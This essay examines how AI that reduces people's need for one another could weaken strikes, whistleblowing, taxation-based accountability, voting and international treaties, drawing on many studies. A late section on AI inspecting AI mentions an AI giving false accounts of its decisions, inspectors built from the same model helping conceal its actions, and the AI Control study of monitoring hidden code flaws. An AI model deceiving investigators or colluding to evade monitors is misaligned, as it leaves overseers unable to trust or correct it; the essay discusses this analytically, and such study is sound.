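A company's response to its researchers' safety concerns depends partly on how many of them are ready to leave and how much each departure would hurt. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and some of them want it to delay a model they think is unsafe. The delay would cost $2 billion, and each researcher who left would cost $10 million in lost progress. A purely commercial company would agree to the delay once 200 were clearly ready to leave, because 200 × $10 million = $2 billion. If AI agents can take over part of a departing researcher's work, each departure costs the company less, so more researchers must be ready to leave before it agrees to the delay.

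| Share of a leaver's work that agents can do | Loss per leaver | Leavers needed to win the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 200 |
| Half | $5 million | 400 |
| 80% | $2 million | 1,000 (everyone) |
| 90% | $1 million | 2,000 (twice the staff) |

As each researcher's leverage falls, more of them have to act together to have an effect, so their willingness to act matters more, until even all of them acting together would not be enough. Persuading 400 colleagues to risk their jobs is much harder than persuading 200, and harder still if they rarely talk. At OpenAI, agents now do some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and staff use the human-run support channels less, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Talking to support staff is one way for researchers to find out whether people in other teams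 share their doubts.

It isn't clear how far down this table the companies are. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the rate in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. Because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, these success rates are also weak evidence of what share of a researcher's whole job an agent could do. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

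For now, AI may increase researchers' leverage. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for their agents' computing. If a researcher's departure left her agents without direction, losing her might cost $20 million instead of $10 million, and 100 researchers would be enough to win the delay.

They would lose this advantage once agents could direct the work themselves. At OpenAI, agents still rarely did high-level planning in the first eight months of 2026, but the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Anthropic said in September that AI already "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*).

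Leaking depends on what employees know rather than what they produce, so a single well-informed employee can leak damaging evidence even if she is easy to replace. But when AI agents run the experiments, fewer people see the results, and a journalist may struggle to find a second source. Mills reports a debate about whether companies should keep future frontier models internal instead of releasing them. If they did, outsiders would have little chance to discover problems themselves and would rely even more on employees to report them.

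Replaceable staff could also make a company easier to control from above. OpenAI's board couldn't keep Altman out in 2023 because the company couldn't run without the staff who wanted him back. If AI agents could continue the research without those staff, a board would find it easier to remove a chief executive who ignored safety. But a chief executive who controlled the agents could ignore the staff just as easily. So AI's effect on oversight depends partly on who can give the agents orders.

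### Strikers, taxpayers and soldiers

Workers outside the laboratories have used strikes to set rules for AI. In 2023, about 11,500 Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for 148 days. Their new contract lets writers refuse to use AI and stops studios from treating its output as a writer's work. The strike depended on the writers' willingness to go almost five months without pay from the studios, and on their leverage, since the studios had nowhere else to get scripts. Studios could wait much longer if they had an AI that wrote usable scripts.

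*Gradual Disempowerment* extends this reasoning from employers to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and these institutions can't run without people's work, taxes and cooperation. They think the second reason may matter more. It would disappear if AI could supply what people now supply, even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

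Even a selfish ruler may have reason to pay for schools. Suppose he takes 40% of what people earn, and a year of schooling costs him $1,000 per pupil and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $3,000. He gets $1,200 back, so he pays for it. If AI competes for the same jobs and schooling raises earnings by only $1,500, he gets back $600 and stops paying. Children then get an education only if voters insist on it or if he cares about them.

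Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of self-interest helped create modern democracies. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would make such refusals less of a threat to him.

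Sharing the profits from AI wouldn't necessarily solve this. If most people lived on state payments, they would have money, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have leverage over its citizens instead of the other way round.

People who lose one kind of leverage can sometimes fall back on another. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that this has often saved democracies. When the rich captured a government, for example, the threat of unrest could restore the balance. They worry that AI could weaken people's economic, military, political and ideological power all at once.

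This argument has several critics. The careers charity 80,000 Hours takes the risk seriously but lists reasons to doubt that it is a pressing problem. For instance, if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced AI may help them solve this one too. Humanity could also lose some influence without suffering a catastrophe.

Other critics expect societies to adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that people may now have years to adjust instead of decades. They also draw on the economist Daron Acemoglu to argue that concentrated profits from AI could erode the political capacity people need to adjust.

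Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They have mostly stopped working, can't serve in the army and often receive more from the state than they pay in. Politicians court them because they vote in large numbers, even though a government that served only those it needed would neglect them. A defender of the theory can reply that pensioners have children who work and that workers expect to grow old, so cutting pensions would anger people the government does need. Nobody knows whether the vote would protect people as well in a country where almost everyone was in the pensioners' position.

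### Does oil money make governments less accountable?

Oil provides a partial test, because it lets a government raise money without much help from its citizens. Political scientists call countries that live on such income rentier states. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were more authoritarian, including outside the Middle East.

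But oil exporters may differ from other countries for reasons other than oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over much longer periods and did not find that they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Some of their results suggested a benefit to democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014) argue in *The Big Oil Change* that oil wealth became an obstacle to democracy only after governments in developing countries seized control of the industry in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. If this is right, money weakens accountability when it reaches the government without first going to citizens. A government that taxed AI companies heavily and its people lightly would be in this position. If the companies kept the money, politicians might come to depend on them instead.

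Studies of towns and neighbourhoods allow cleaner comparisons. Lucie Gadenne's *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017) examines a programme that helped Brazilian municipalities collect more of their own taxes. The municipalities spent the extra revenue on more and better school facilities, whereas extra grants from central government brought no such improvement. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) describes an experiment in a large Congolese city that randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods would face a property tax campaign. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work, an increase of 31%.

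The Congolese result suggests that being taxed can make citizens more willing to use the leverage that paying taxes gives them. Only about one owner in nine paid the tax, so the government hardly depended on the money, yet the demand for payment made people more inclined to speak up. If AI profits replaced most taxes on work, governments might have less reason to listen to citizens, and citizens might make fewer demands.

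Institutions built in other circumstances can withstand this. Norway was an established democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Tolerance in India's medieval ports also outlasted the trade that created it. But an oil-rich government still needs clerks, police officers and soldiers. If AI replaced them, Norway's experience would be a less reliable guide.

### Voters who punish and clubs that recruit

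People who have lost their value as workers and taxpayers may still have the vote. It protects them only if enough of them use it to punish politicians who misbehave. Since one vote almost never decides an election, this depends on people being willing to vote even when their own vote is unlikely to change the result.

In *Social Capital and Political Accountability* (2013), Nannicini, Stella and colleagues examined how Italian voters treated members of parliament who were investigated by prosecutors or often missed votes. Voters punished both kinds of misconduct much more in places with high social capital, meaning the shared values and beliefs that help people cooperate. The researchers suggest that civic-minded voters ask what is good for society, while others may keep a crooked politician who brings money to the district. Similarly, if a data centre pays for a town's new school, its voters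 might re-elect a senator who blocks AI safety tests.

The study measured social capital mainly by how much blood people donated. Blood donors help strangers they will never meet, so the result suggests that general public spirit helps hold politicians to account. It is weaker evidence on whether people have to need their neighbours to develop that spirit. Italians also give more blood in the richer north, and although the study adjusted for other differences between places, it can't rule out that some of them help explain the result.

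Close ties helped destroy a democracy in Germany. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth collected records of clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities between the world wars. Most were ordinary groups such as choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' associations. People joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs per person. In a town one standard deviation above the average, which is roughly where the top sixth begins, they joined at least 15% faster.

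The link between clubs and Nazi membership disappeared in German states with more stable governments. Ties between people seem to help whoever is organising, and a society's institutions affect who that is. If AI left people with fewer ties, a campaign for AI safety would find it harder to recruit, but so would a violent movement or a company that wanted residents to fight regulation.

### The 2026 midterms

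Organised pressure over AI grew in the United States as more people used AI. It should have weakened if using AI already made people less able to act together. According to one count in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), voters chose to restrict or ban data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than 130 of their candidates for Congress or governor had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

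Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the AI industry's main campaign group lost the only competitive race it spent money on, while groups that favour stricter safety rules did well. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires companies to test their most powerful models and get approval for them. The president would still have to sign it, and in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the Democrats to divide over what to do.

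Few people voted mainly because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5% of voters in one national poll named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, and 3% of respondents in another called AI the country's most important problem. But in a September poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups for AI safety, argues that a small number of intense voters can still matter. Hashim and colleagues compare them to voters who care most about guns or abortion, who have swung elections without ever being a majority.

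The midterms are good evidence against the claim that AI has already made Americans too isolated to organise. They are weaker evidence about the future. People still need each other nearly as much as they did before AI, so the midterms could barely test what happens when that need falls. The local campaigns also concerned buildings that residents could see and, in many cases, electricity bills they had to pay. Elinor Ostrom found that people organise to protect a resource when they have a large stake in it, as residents do in their power supply. It is much harder to feel a similar stake in how a laboratory tests its models.

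Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton that companies can move data centres to another state or country. So a town can block a data centre without making any model safer. Safety rules need cooperation among people who don't share a town, a power bill or much else.

### Institutions that were already weak

Some people think those who worry about AI overestimate how much people cooperate now. American unions, for example, lost much of their strength long before chatbots could automate office work. About 20% of American workers belonged to a union in 1983 and about 10% in 2024. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that Americans had been withdrawing from clubs, meetings and dinner parties since the 1960s.

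Ordinary voters may not have had much influence to lose. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy questions and found that what average citizens wanted had almost no effect on what the government did, after controlling for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, looked at the same data and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time.

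If institutions are already weak, a further loss could do more damage than it would in a healthy democracy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that AI would intensify existing inequalities of political influence. But voters restricted data centres in 2026 even after half a century of decline in unions and clubs. Campaigners evidently found other ways to reach them, which suggests that politics can survive with fewer close ties than people who worry about AI assume.

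### Regulators, courts and the people who come to them

Regulators have legal powers but still rely on the public to tell them what is going wrong. Many agencies must read and consider the comments people send them. One person with an AI can now produce thousands of distinct, plausible comments at almost no cost. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect agencies to respond with longer forms or paid fast lanes, which would favour people with more time and money.

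Even if every comment came from a real citizen, officials would learn less from them. A careful letter used to show that someone cared enough to spend an evening writing it. Once an AI can write that letter in seconds, officials will find it hard to tell how strongly the sender feels.

AI could also deprive investigators of witnesses. When people have helped to hide a failed safety test, investigators can question them under oath and compare their stories. An AI can give a convincing but false account of how it made a decision, and nobody has a reliable way to cross-examine it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that an AI also has no reputation to protect and can't fear prison. Better records of what an AI did could replace some of the missing testimony, but only if the law makes companies keep them and hand them over.

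Taiwan has consulted the public in a way that depended much less on people's existing ties. In 2024, when fake advertisements that used AI to impersonate public figures were spreading on social media, the government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI combined their proposals the same day. The citizens recommended making platforms liable for such advertisements, among other measures, and parliament passed a law with support from several parties. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The participants didn't have to know each other or organise anything because the state organised the consultation, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might not consult them.

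Courts can act when very few people cooperate. One injured person with a good lawyer can make a company answer for its conduct, while getting a law through Congress may take thousands of campaigners. Newton notes that Congress never passed meaningful rules for social media after 2016, which left judges and juries to do most of the regulating. People don't have to be economically useful to sue, so those who had lost their leverage as workers could still bring a case. AI could also help them prepare a claim they couldn't otherwise afford.

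Lawsuits brought by public officials depend more on voters. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and then highlighted the case in campaign advertisements, according to Hashim and colleagues. An official who expected no reward from voters would have less reason to sue a rich company. Courts mostly award damages after harm has happened, so they offer little protection against an AI disaster too large for any company to pay for.

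## Could shared danger, or AI itself, sustain cooperation when need is gone?

No AI assistant can make up for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Under the earlier condition for enforcing a rule, losing control of AI would be an enormous loss, and a substitute could offset almost none of it. People might therefore still have an incentive to enforce rules on AI even if they lost interest in enforcing other rules.

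### A danger with no substitute

One person can do very little about the danger from AI. Suppose a citizen values her life at $10 million, roughly as American regulators would, and an evening of campaigning lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a billion. That evening is worth one cent to her. A researcher at an AI laboratory might lower the chance by one in a thousand by speaking up. That is worth $10,000 to her, which may be less than she would lose if she lost her job. People who leave the campaigning to others would be just as safe, so the free-rider problem remains however great the danger is.

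The calculation changes if the citizen cares about strangers. Her evening of campaigning is worth $80 million in total to the world's other eight billion or so people. If she gives each of their lives a millionth of the weight she gives her own, the evening is worth $80 to her, which may be enough to persuade her to campaign. So shared danger can replace mutual need only among people who care at least slightly about strangers. AI might erode that concern, but it would have to disappear almost completely before campaigning stopped being worthwhile to her.

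Few people make such calculations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about threats to jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and messages about threats to human existence had the least in every demographic group. This is a problem for the argument, because AI can partly make up for some of the harms that people respond to most. Someone who loses her job to AI might receive a share of its profits and spend her free time with an AI companion.

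People also disagree about whether the danger is real. *Why They Disagree* extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk from podcast interviews, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. One of the optimists, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, which would block such attacks like a spam filter. If he is right, people have a substitute for some kinds of collective protection. The guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about what matters. Evidence could settle such disagreements, though the most convincing evidence might come from an accident.

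### Epidemics, wars and storms

The COVID-19 pandemic threatened nearly everyone at once, as dangerous AI might. In *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 people, mostly in Europe, up to 14 times between March and August 2020. They asked, for example, how willing people were to take in a neighbour for a week if the neighbour's home became unlivable. Over that time, people agreed more strongly that they and their neighbourhood "rise and fall together", yet they became slightly less willing to help.

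People who felt a strong sense of shared fate throughout did stay more willing to help. But they may just have been kinder to begin with, since nobody could randomly assign people to feel this way. The pandemic is also a slightly unfair test, because the danger gave people a common interest but also a reason to avoid each other, since a house guest could bring the virus. A rogue AI wouldn't give people that reason, because taking in a neighbour wouldn't expose them to it.

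Guevara Beltran and colleagues also review research suggesting that crises often produce a short burst of help. Volunteering in the United States doubled after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but was back to normal after two weeks. Activity in online mutual aid groups jumped in March 2020 and had returned to its earlier level by July. One study found a more lasting effect, in which Americans shared more money in a dictator game whenever COVID posed a greater threat where they lived. A two-week burst could help pass a law that is already drafted, but it wouldn't keep an inspectorate funded for ten years.

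War seems to have longer-lasting effects. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reanalysed 16 studies that compared people who had suffered more and less violence in the same war. In Sierra Leone, for example, people were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings if someone in their household had died, been injured or been forced to flee. Across the studies, exposure to violence raised a combined measure of cooperation by a modest 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect didn't fade over the years.

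Violence made people take part more without making them trust more. In experimental games, it also made them more generous, mainly towards their own group, by about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect on generosity towards outsiders was 0.04, which rests on only four studies and could be due to chance. Whom people count as their own group may depend on who attacks them. Bauer and colleagues suggest that a civil war can deepen divisions within a country, while an attack from outside might unite it. By that reasoning, an AI that threatened everyone might unite humanity, but no war has tested this.

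It also isn't clear that danger made these people cooperate. War destroys houses and savings and leaves people without police protection, so its victims may need their neighbours more. Bauer and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with stronger group norms and a change in what survivors value, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any of them. If need is the explanation, a threat from AI wouldn't have the same effect on people whom AI was keeping comfortable.

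Studies of two natural disasters give little support to the idea that danger makes people kinder. *Property Damage and Exposure to Other People in Distress Differentially Predict Prosocial* describes games played with the same 164 people in Vanuatu before and after Cyclone Pam in 2015. They were generally less generous after the cyclone, to both their own group and outsiders. Hoenow, Karki and Burger (2025), in *Environmental attitudes and prosociality following a natural disaster*, found only limited differences in generosity after the German floods of 2021.

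*Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* found that, across 64 countries, people who had recently lived through a disaster were less inclined to help others on average. The effects were strongest in places with poor safety nets or little social cohesion. If the same holds for dangers from AI, a society that had lost its cohesion would be the least likely to cooperate in an emergency.

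### Robots as outsiders

AI might also unite people by making the differences between them look small. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested this in six studies with 3,312 participants. In one study, participants gave bonuses to workers in an imaginary community. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers on average. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29, which could be due to chance.

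In another study, participants rated how they would feel about having immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations as a doctor, a military commander or their child's spouse. Those who also had to rate a humanoid robot in these roles rated the humans about eight points higher on a 100-point scale. Some of this difference may arise simply because people seem more appealing when compared with a robot. Overall, reminders of robots reduced prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though one of the six studies found no overall effect. However, Jackson and colleagues also report that, among 37 countries, prejudice had increased more in those that automated fastest, partly because unemployment had risen there.

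*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) is the nearest thing to a replication. It reports eight studies, two of which used news pages based on those from the earlier research to make people think about robots. In one of these two, with 400 participants, a stronger sense of threat made people less willing to help members of other groups, but no less willing to help members of their own. In a separate experiment, people who felt more threatened by robots did less when asked to write letters of encouragement to people who needed help.

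The two teams measured different things, and a person can become less prejudiced without becoming more helpful. Still, if robots made people see all humans as one group, those people should have become more willing to help outsiders. Xu and colleagues argue that robots seem to take scarce jobs, and from some people before others, so people don't feel they face the threat together. This fits 12 other studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines*, that link resistance to automation with dislike of immigrants.

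Losing control of AI would threaten everyone, and that shared danger might unite people. But AI is likely to cause job losses first, and those set people against each other.

### Treaties between countries that hardly trade

Governments may need each other less as well. If AI lets a country make what it now imports, the country has less to lose from a quarrel with its suppliers.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether trade prevents war. *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett, 1997) found that countries that traded more with each other had fewer military disputes. *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) found that very close trading ties made disputes more likely. *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny, 2004) concluded that conflict reduces trade but that trade doesn't reduce conflict.

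In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found that two countries were less likely to fight between 1950 and 2000 if they traded a lot with each other. But a country that traded a lot with the rest of the world was more likely to fight any particular partner, because it could replace that partner more easily. Suppose a war would cost a country $100 billion in trade with its enemy. If it can get 80% of those goods elsewhere, it loses only $20 billion. An AI that runs the country's factories at home could have the same effect, and it would also reduce the country's need for the rest of the world.

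But agreements on dangerous technology don't seem to require trade. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. In 1972, when they signed their first treaties to limit nuclear missiles and missile defences, only about 1% of American exports went to the Soviet Union. Under their 1987 treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors in to check. The two countries didn't need each other's goods, but each could destroy the other, so neither wanted the other to panic or have an accident.

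If AI makes countries self-sufficient, they could still agree on how to control it, but they may lack two things that helped the Americans and Soviets. Neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, and each could count much of the other's arsenal by satellite. Chatham House, a British research institute for international affairs, argues that the United States and China each hope AI will bring a strategic advantage that the other can't match. It adds that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and how it trains them, while the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It thinks lasting international rules may come only after a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments without anyone firing a nuclear weapon, but a first AI crisis might cause more harm.

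Self-sufficiency could also affect which countries have a say. Training the most powerful models takes advanced chips, which a few companies design and make, so governments that control the supply can set conditions on who gets them. They would lose this leverage if AI helped other countries make chips as good. On the other hand, Chatham House observes that many smaller powers have little desire for strict rules because they fear losing access to American or Chinese technology. A country with capable AI of its own could be more outspoken.

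Public pressure may also have helped bring about nuclear treaties. In June 1982, around a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race. Historians disagree about how much such protests influenced Ronald Reagan, who signed the 1987 treaty. If they did influence him, the danger that governments shared led to cooperation partly because ordinary people were willing to protest.

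### Machines that mediate and inspect

AI might make up for some lost cooperation by helping people to agree. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in small groups, and each wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one likely to have the broadest support. Members then criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

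Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Participants never spoke to each other, so the method suits a society whose members have few ties. But those members could reach an agreement without learning whom to call when someone breaks it.

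Public bodies have since used similar methods on a larger scale. Taiwan's assembly on fake advertisements met in the same year. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the next 25 years. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted their proposals into themes. Neither case shows that AI can make people do their share once they have agreed.

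One experiment suggests that AI can help sustain cooperation. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues put people in networks where each could pay to benefit those they had links with. In some networks, an AI recommended which links to make and which to break. By the end, 77.7% of choices in those networks were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in networks with fixed links. The AI steered people who contributed nothing into small groups of generous people rather than isolating them, and many began to contribute. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites evidence that artificial agents placed inside groups can make people favour their own side less. It also cites a mathematical model in which agents that copied the other players made it easier for cooperation to get started.

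AI can also do some of the work of catching rule-breakers, which most people would rather avoid. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used AI to find ships in satellite images, and estimated that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels don't appear in public tracking systems. No coastguard could have searched that much ocean by eye. However, people still have to enforce the rules. Brazil began using satellite alerts for illegal logging in 2004, and together with other policies they helped reduce deforestation by around 80% by 2012. After 2019 the government enforced the law less, and deforestation rose even though the alerts continued.

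When people use AI to monitor AI, their oversight depends on the technology they are trying to oversee. Google, which owns both DeepMind and Jigsaw, is already a mild example. If citizens used DeepMind's and Jigsaw's tools to decide how to regulate AI, they would be relying on Google, a company they might regulate, to summarise their views. They couldn't easily check whether the summary was fair, even if it was.

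Automated inspectors may also share the weaknesses of the systems they inspect. Suppose an AI inspector misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a second inspector also misses 10%, independently of the first, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% get past both. If both are built from the same model and have the same blind spots, 10% still get past. Two inspectors built from the model under inspection might even help conceal its actions.

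AI can sometimes help oversee AI. Accountants audit other accountants, and this works tolerably well when the auditor answers to someone else. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar arrangement, in which a weaker model that the researchers trusted checked code from a stronger one they didn't, and people examined the most suspicious cases. This caught most attempts to insert hidden flaws. But it works only if the weaker model can follow what the stronger one is doing, and if people are willing to read the warnings and act on them. AI inspectors can reduce the number of people that oversight needs, perhaps a great deal, but someone must still be able to dismiss the inspectors and have enough public support to do so against a rich company's wishes.

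### Less to fight over and more time

AI could also reduce negative interdependence, as when two trainees no longer have to compete for one supervisor's attention. If it made food, energy and medical care cheap, people would have fewer reasons to see each other as rivals.

Some rivalry would survive any amount of wealth, though, because people also compete for status, which nobody can mass-produce. In *Is more always better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked students and staff at Harvard to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the second they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, where they would earn less but be ahead of everyone else. People with these preferences would keep competing even if AI doubled everyone's income.

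The time that AI saves is a more promising benefit, since people could spend it at council meetings or campaigning for an AI safety law. But Americans have gained free time before. *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) estimates that men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women four to eight. Robert Putnam found that Americans withdrew from clubs and meetings over much the same period. When people lost working hours in the recession that began in 2007, about half of that time went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, according to *Time Use During the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013).

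Money without conditions seems to have a similar effect. In an American experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group received $50. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and spent most of the time this freed on leisure. A companion study found little sign that the money made them more active in politics. Recipients gave about $22 a month more to other people, so the extra security seems to have increased personal help more than civic activity.

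A trial in Finland had a more hopeful result for trust. In 2017 and 2018, the government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they could keep if they found work. In a survey near the end, recipients reported more trust in other people and public institutions than other unemployed people did. Only about 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, so the difference in trust may partly reflect who chose to reply. The payment was roughly what recipients would have received in benefits anyway, which suggests that removing conditions may matter more for trust than giving people more money.

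Americans with jobs volunteer more than those without, even though they usually have less free time. In official figures for 2015, 27% of employed people had volunteered in the past year, compared with 23% of the unemployed and 21% of those neither working nor looking for work. Some of the last group were ill or very old, which explains part of the difference. But about two in five volunteers had started because somebody asked them to, usually someone already in the organisation, so people with free time but few acquaintances may never be asked.

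## Can people be kept needing one another, and should they be?

If people often volunteer because somebody asks them, it may help to make sure they keep meeting people who could ask. The best evidence that this can work comes from an experiment with small loans, the same product that caused villagers in Karnataka to lose some of their ties.

### Eighteen minutes a week

*The Economic Returns to Social Interaction* (Feigenberg, Field and Pande, 2013) reports an experiment with a lender in the poorer neighbourhoods of Kolkata. In 2006 the lender gave women loans of about $100 each and put them in groups of roughly ten. The researchers randomly chose 30 groups to meet and repay every week and 38 to meet and repay every month. Meetings lasted 18 minutes on average, and the women chatted while they waited to pay. Each woman was responsible only for her own loan, so she didn't need the others to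 repay theirs.

About 16 months after the loans ended, the researchers visited the women at home and asked about everyone in their original group. By then, most pairs were no longer in a loan group together.

| Contact between two members of the original group | Met monthly | Met weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Times they saw each other in the past 30 days, outside loan meetings | 5.5 | about 7.5 |
| Pairs who celebrated the last Durga Puja festival together | 15% | 22% |
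| Pairs who talked about family matters | 23% | 30% |

The women also took part in a lottery against ten strangers for a shopping voucher worth 200 rupees. Each could give tickets to members of her old group, though every extra ticket reduced her own chance of winning. Giving one ticket cut her expected winnings from about 18 rupees to 17 if her friend would keep the prize, but raised them to 25 if her friend would share it equally. When the prize came as four small vouchers, women from weekly groups were 32% more likely to give a ticket to a group member than women from monthly groups. When it was a single voucher, which is hard to share, there was no clear difference. The women seem to have expected something back, because the form of the prize shouldn't have mattered if the weekly meetings had only made them fonder of each other.

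All the women had the same meeting schedule for their next loan, but those who had previously met weekly defaulted at roughly a third of the rate of the others, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. Feigenberg and colleagues think these women helped each other through hard times, though they may also have monitored each other more closely.

Building ties this way took little time. Weekly groups had at most 33 more meetings than monthly ones, or about ten extra hours per woman. The new ties don't seem to have displaced old ones, since in a smaller lottery women from weekly groups gave as many tickets to people outside their group as women from monthly groups did. But in a survey of 50 of these women, two thirds wanted more friends, and interviews suggested that they had lacked an acceptable reason to leave the house. People who already have an AI to talk to may be less eager to meet their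 neighbours.

### Tools for more than one person

Developers could also build AI that gives people reasons to deal with each other. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that developers should treat interdependence as a core design principle. They call the usual approach "solipsistic" because it trains an AI as if the world would stay the same after its release. They imagine a Friday in San Francisco in 2027 when competing AI booking systems reserve tables that may go unused, and restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Each system does its job, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

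Their remedies are to test AI among people, organisations and other AIs that adapt to it, to build rules and reputations into the places where AI agents deal with each other, and to measure what AI does to its users' skills and judgement. These remedies concern a different kind of interdependence from people needing one another. A restaurant booking system could satisfy all three and still leave diners with no reason to speak to anyone.

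One of their principles relates more closely to the worry about cooperation. They prefer tools that give people more options over tools that make decisions for them. But a tool that only advises can still replace a colleague's advice, as Chow and colleagues' study of office workers suggested.

It may matter more whether people still need each other's agreement. Suppose 20 households share a leaking roof. With separate assistants, each household could get excellent advice on its own interests and never speak to the others. A shared assistant could set out three possible repairs, show what each would cost every household, and wait for the households to vote. Making AI use visible to colleagues may help too, as it did in Chow and colleagues' scenarios. Nobody has tested whether either design keeps real neighbours or colleagues in touch for years.

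### Jobs that only people may do

The law can make people need each other by reserving some decisions for groups of them. American criminal juries have to be unanimous, so in a jury of 12 each juror needs the agreement of the other 11. John Gastil and colleagues found in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010) that people who had rarely voted became more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. That is encouraging because voting isn't part of a juror's job.

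Citizens' assemblies extend the idea to policy. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens recommended ending a near-total ban on abortion, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The assembly helped settle a bitter question, but it gave very few people the experience of deciding together. For each of Ireland's roughly 4 million adults to serve once in 50 years, the country would need 80,000 places, or about 800 assemblies of that size, every year.

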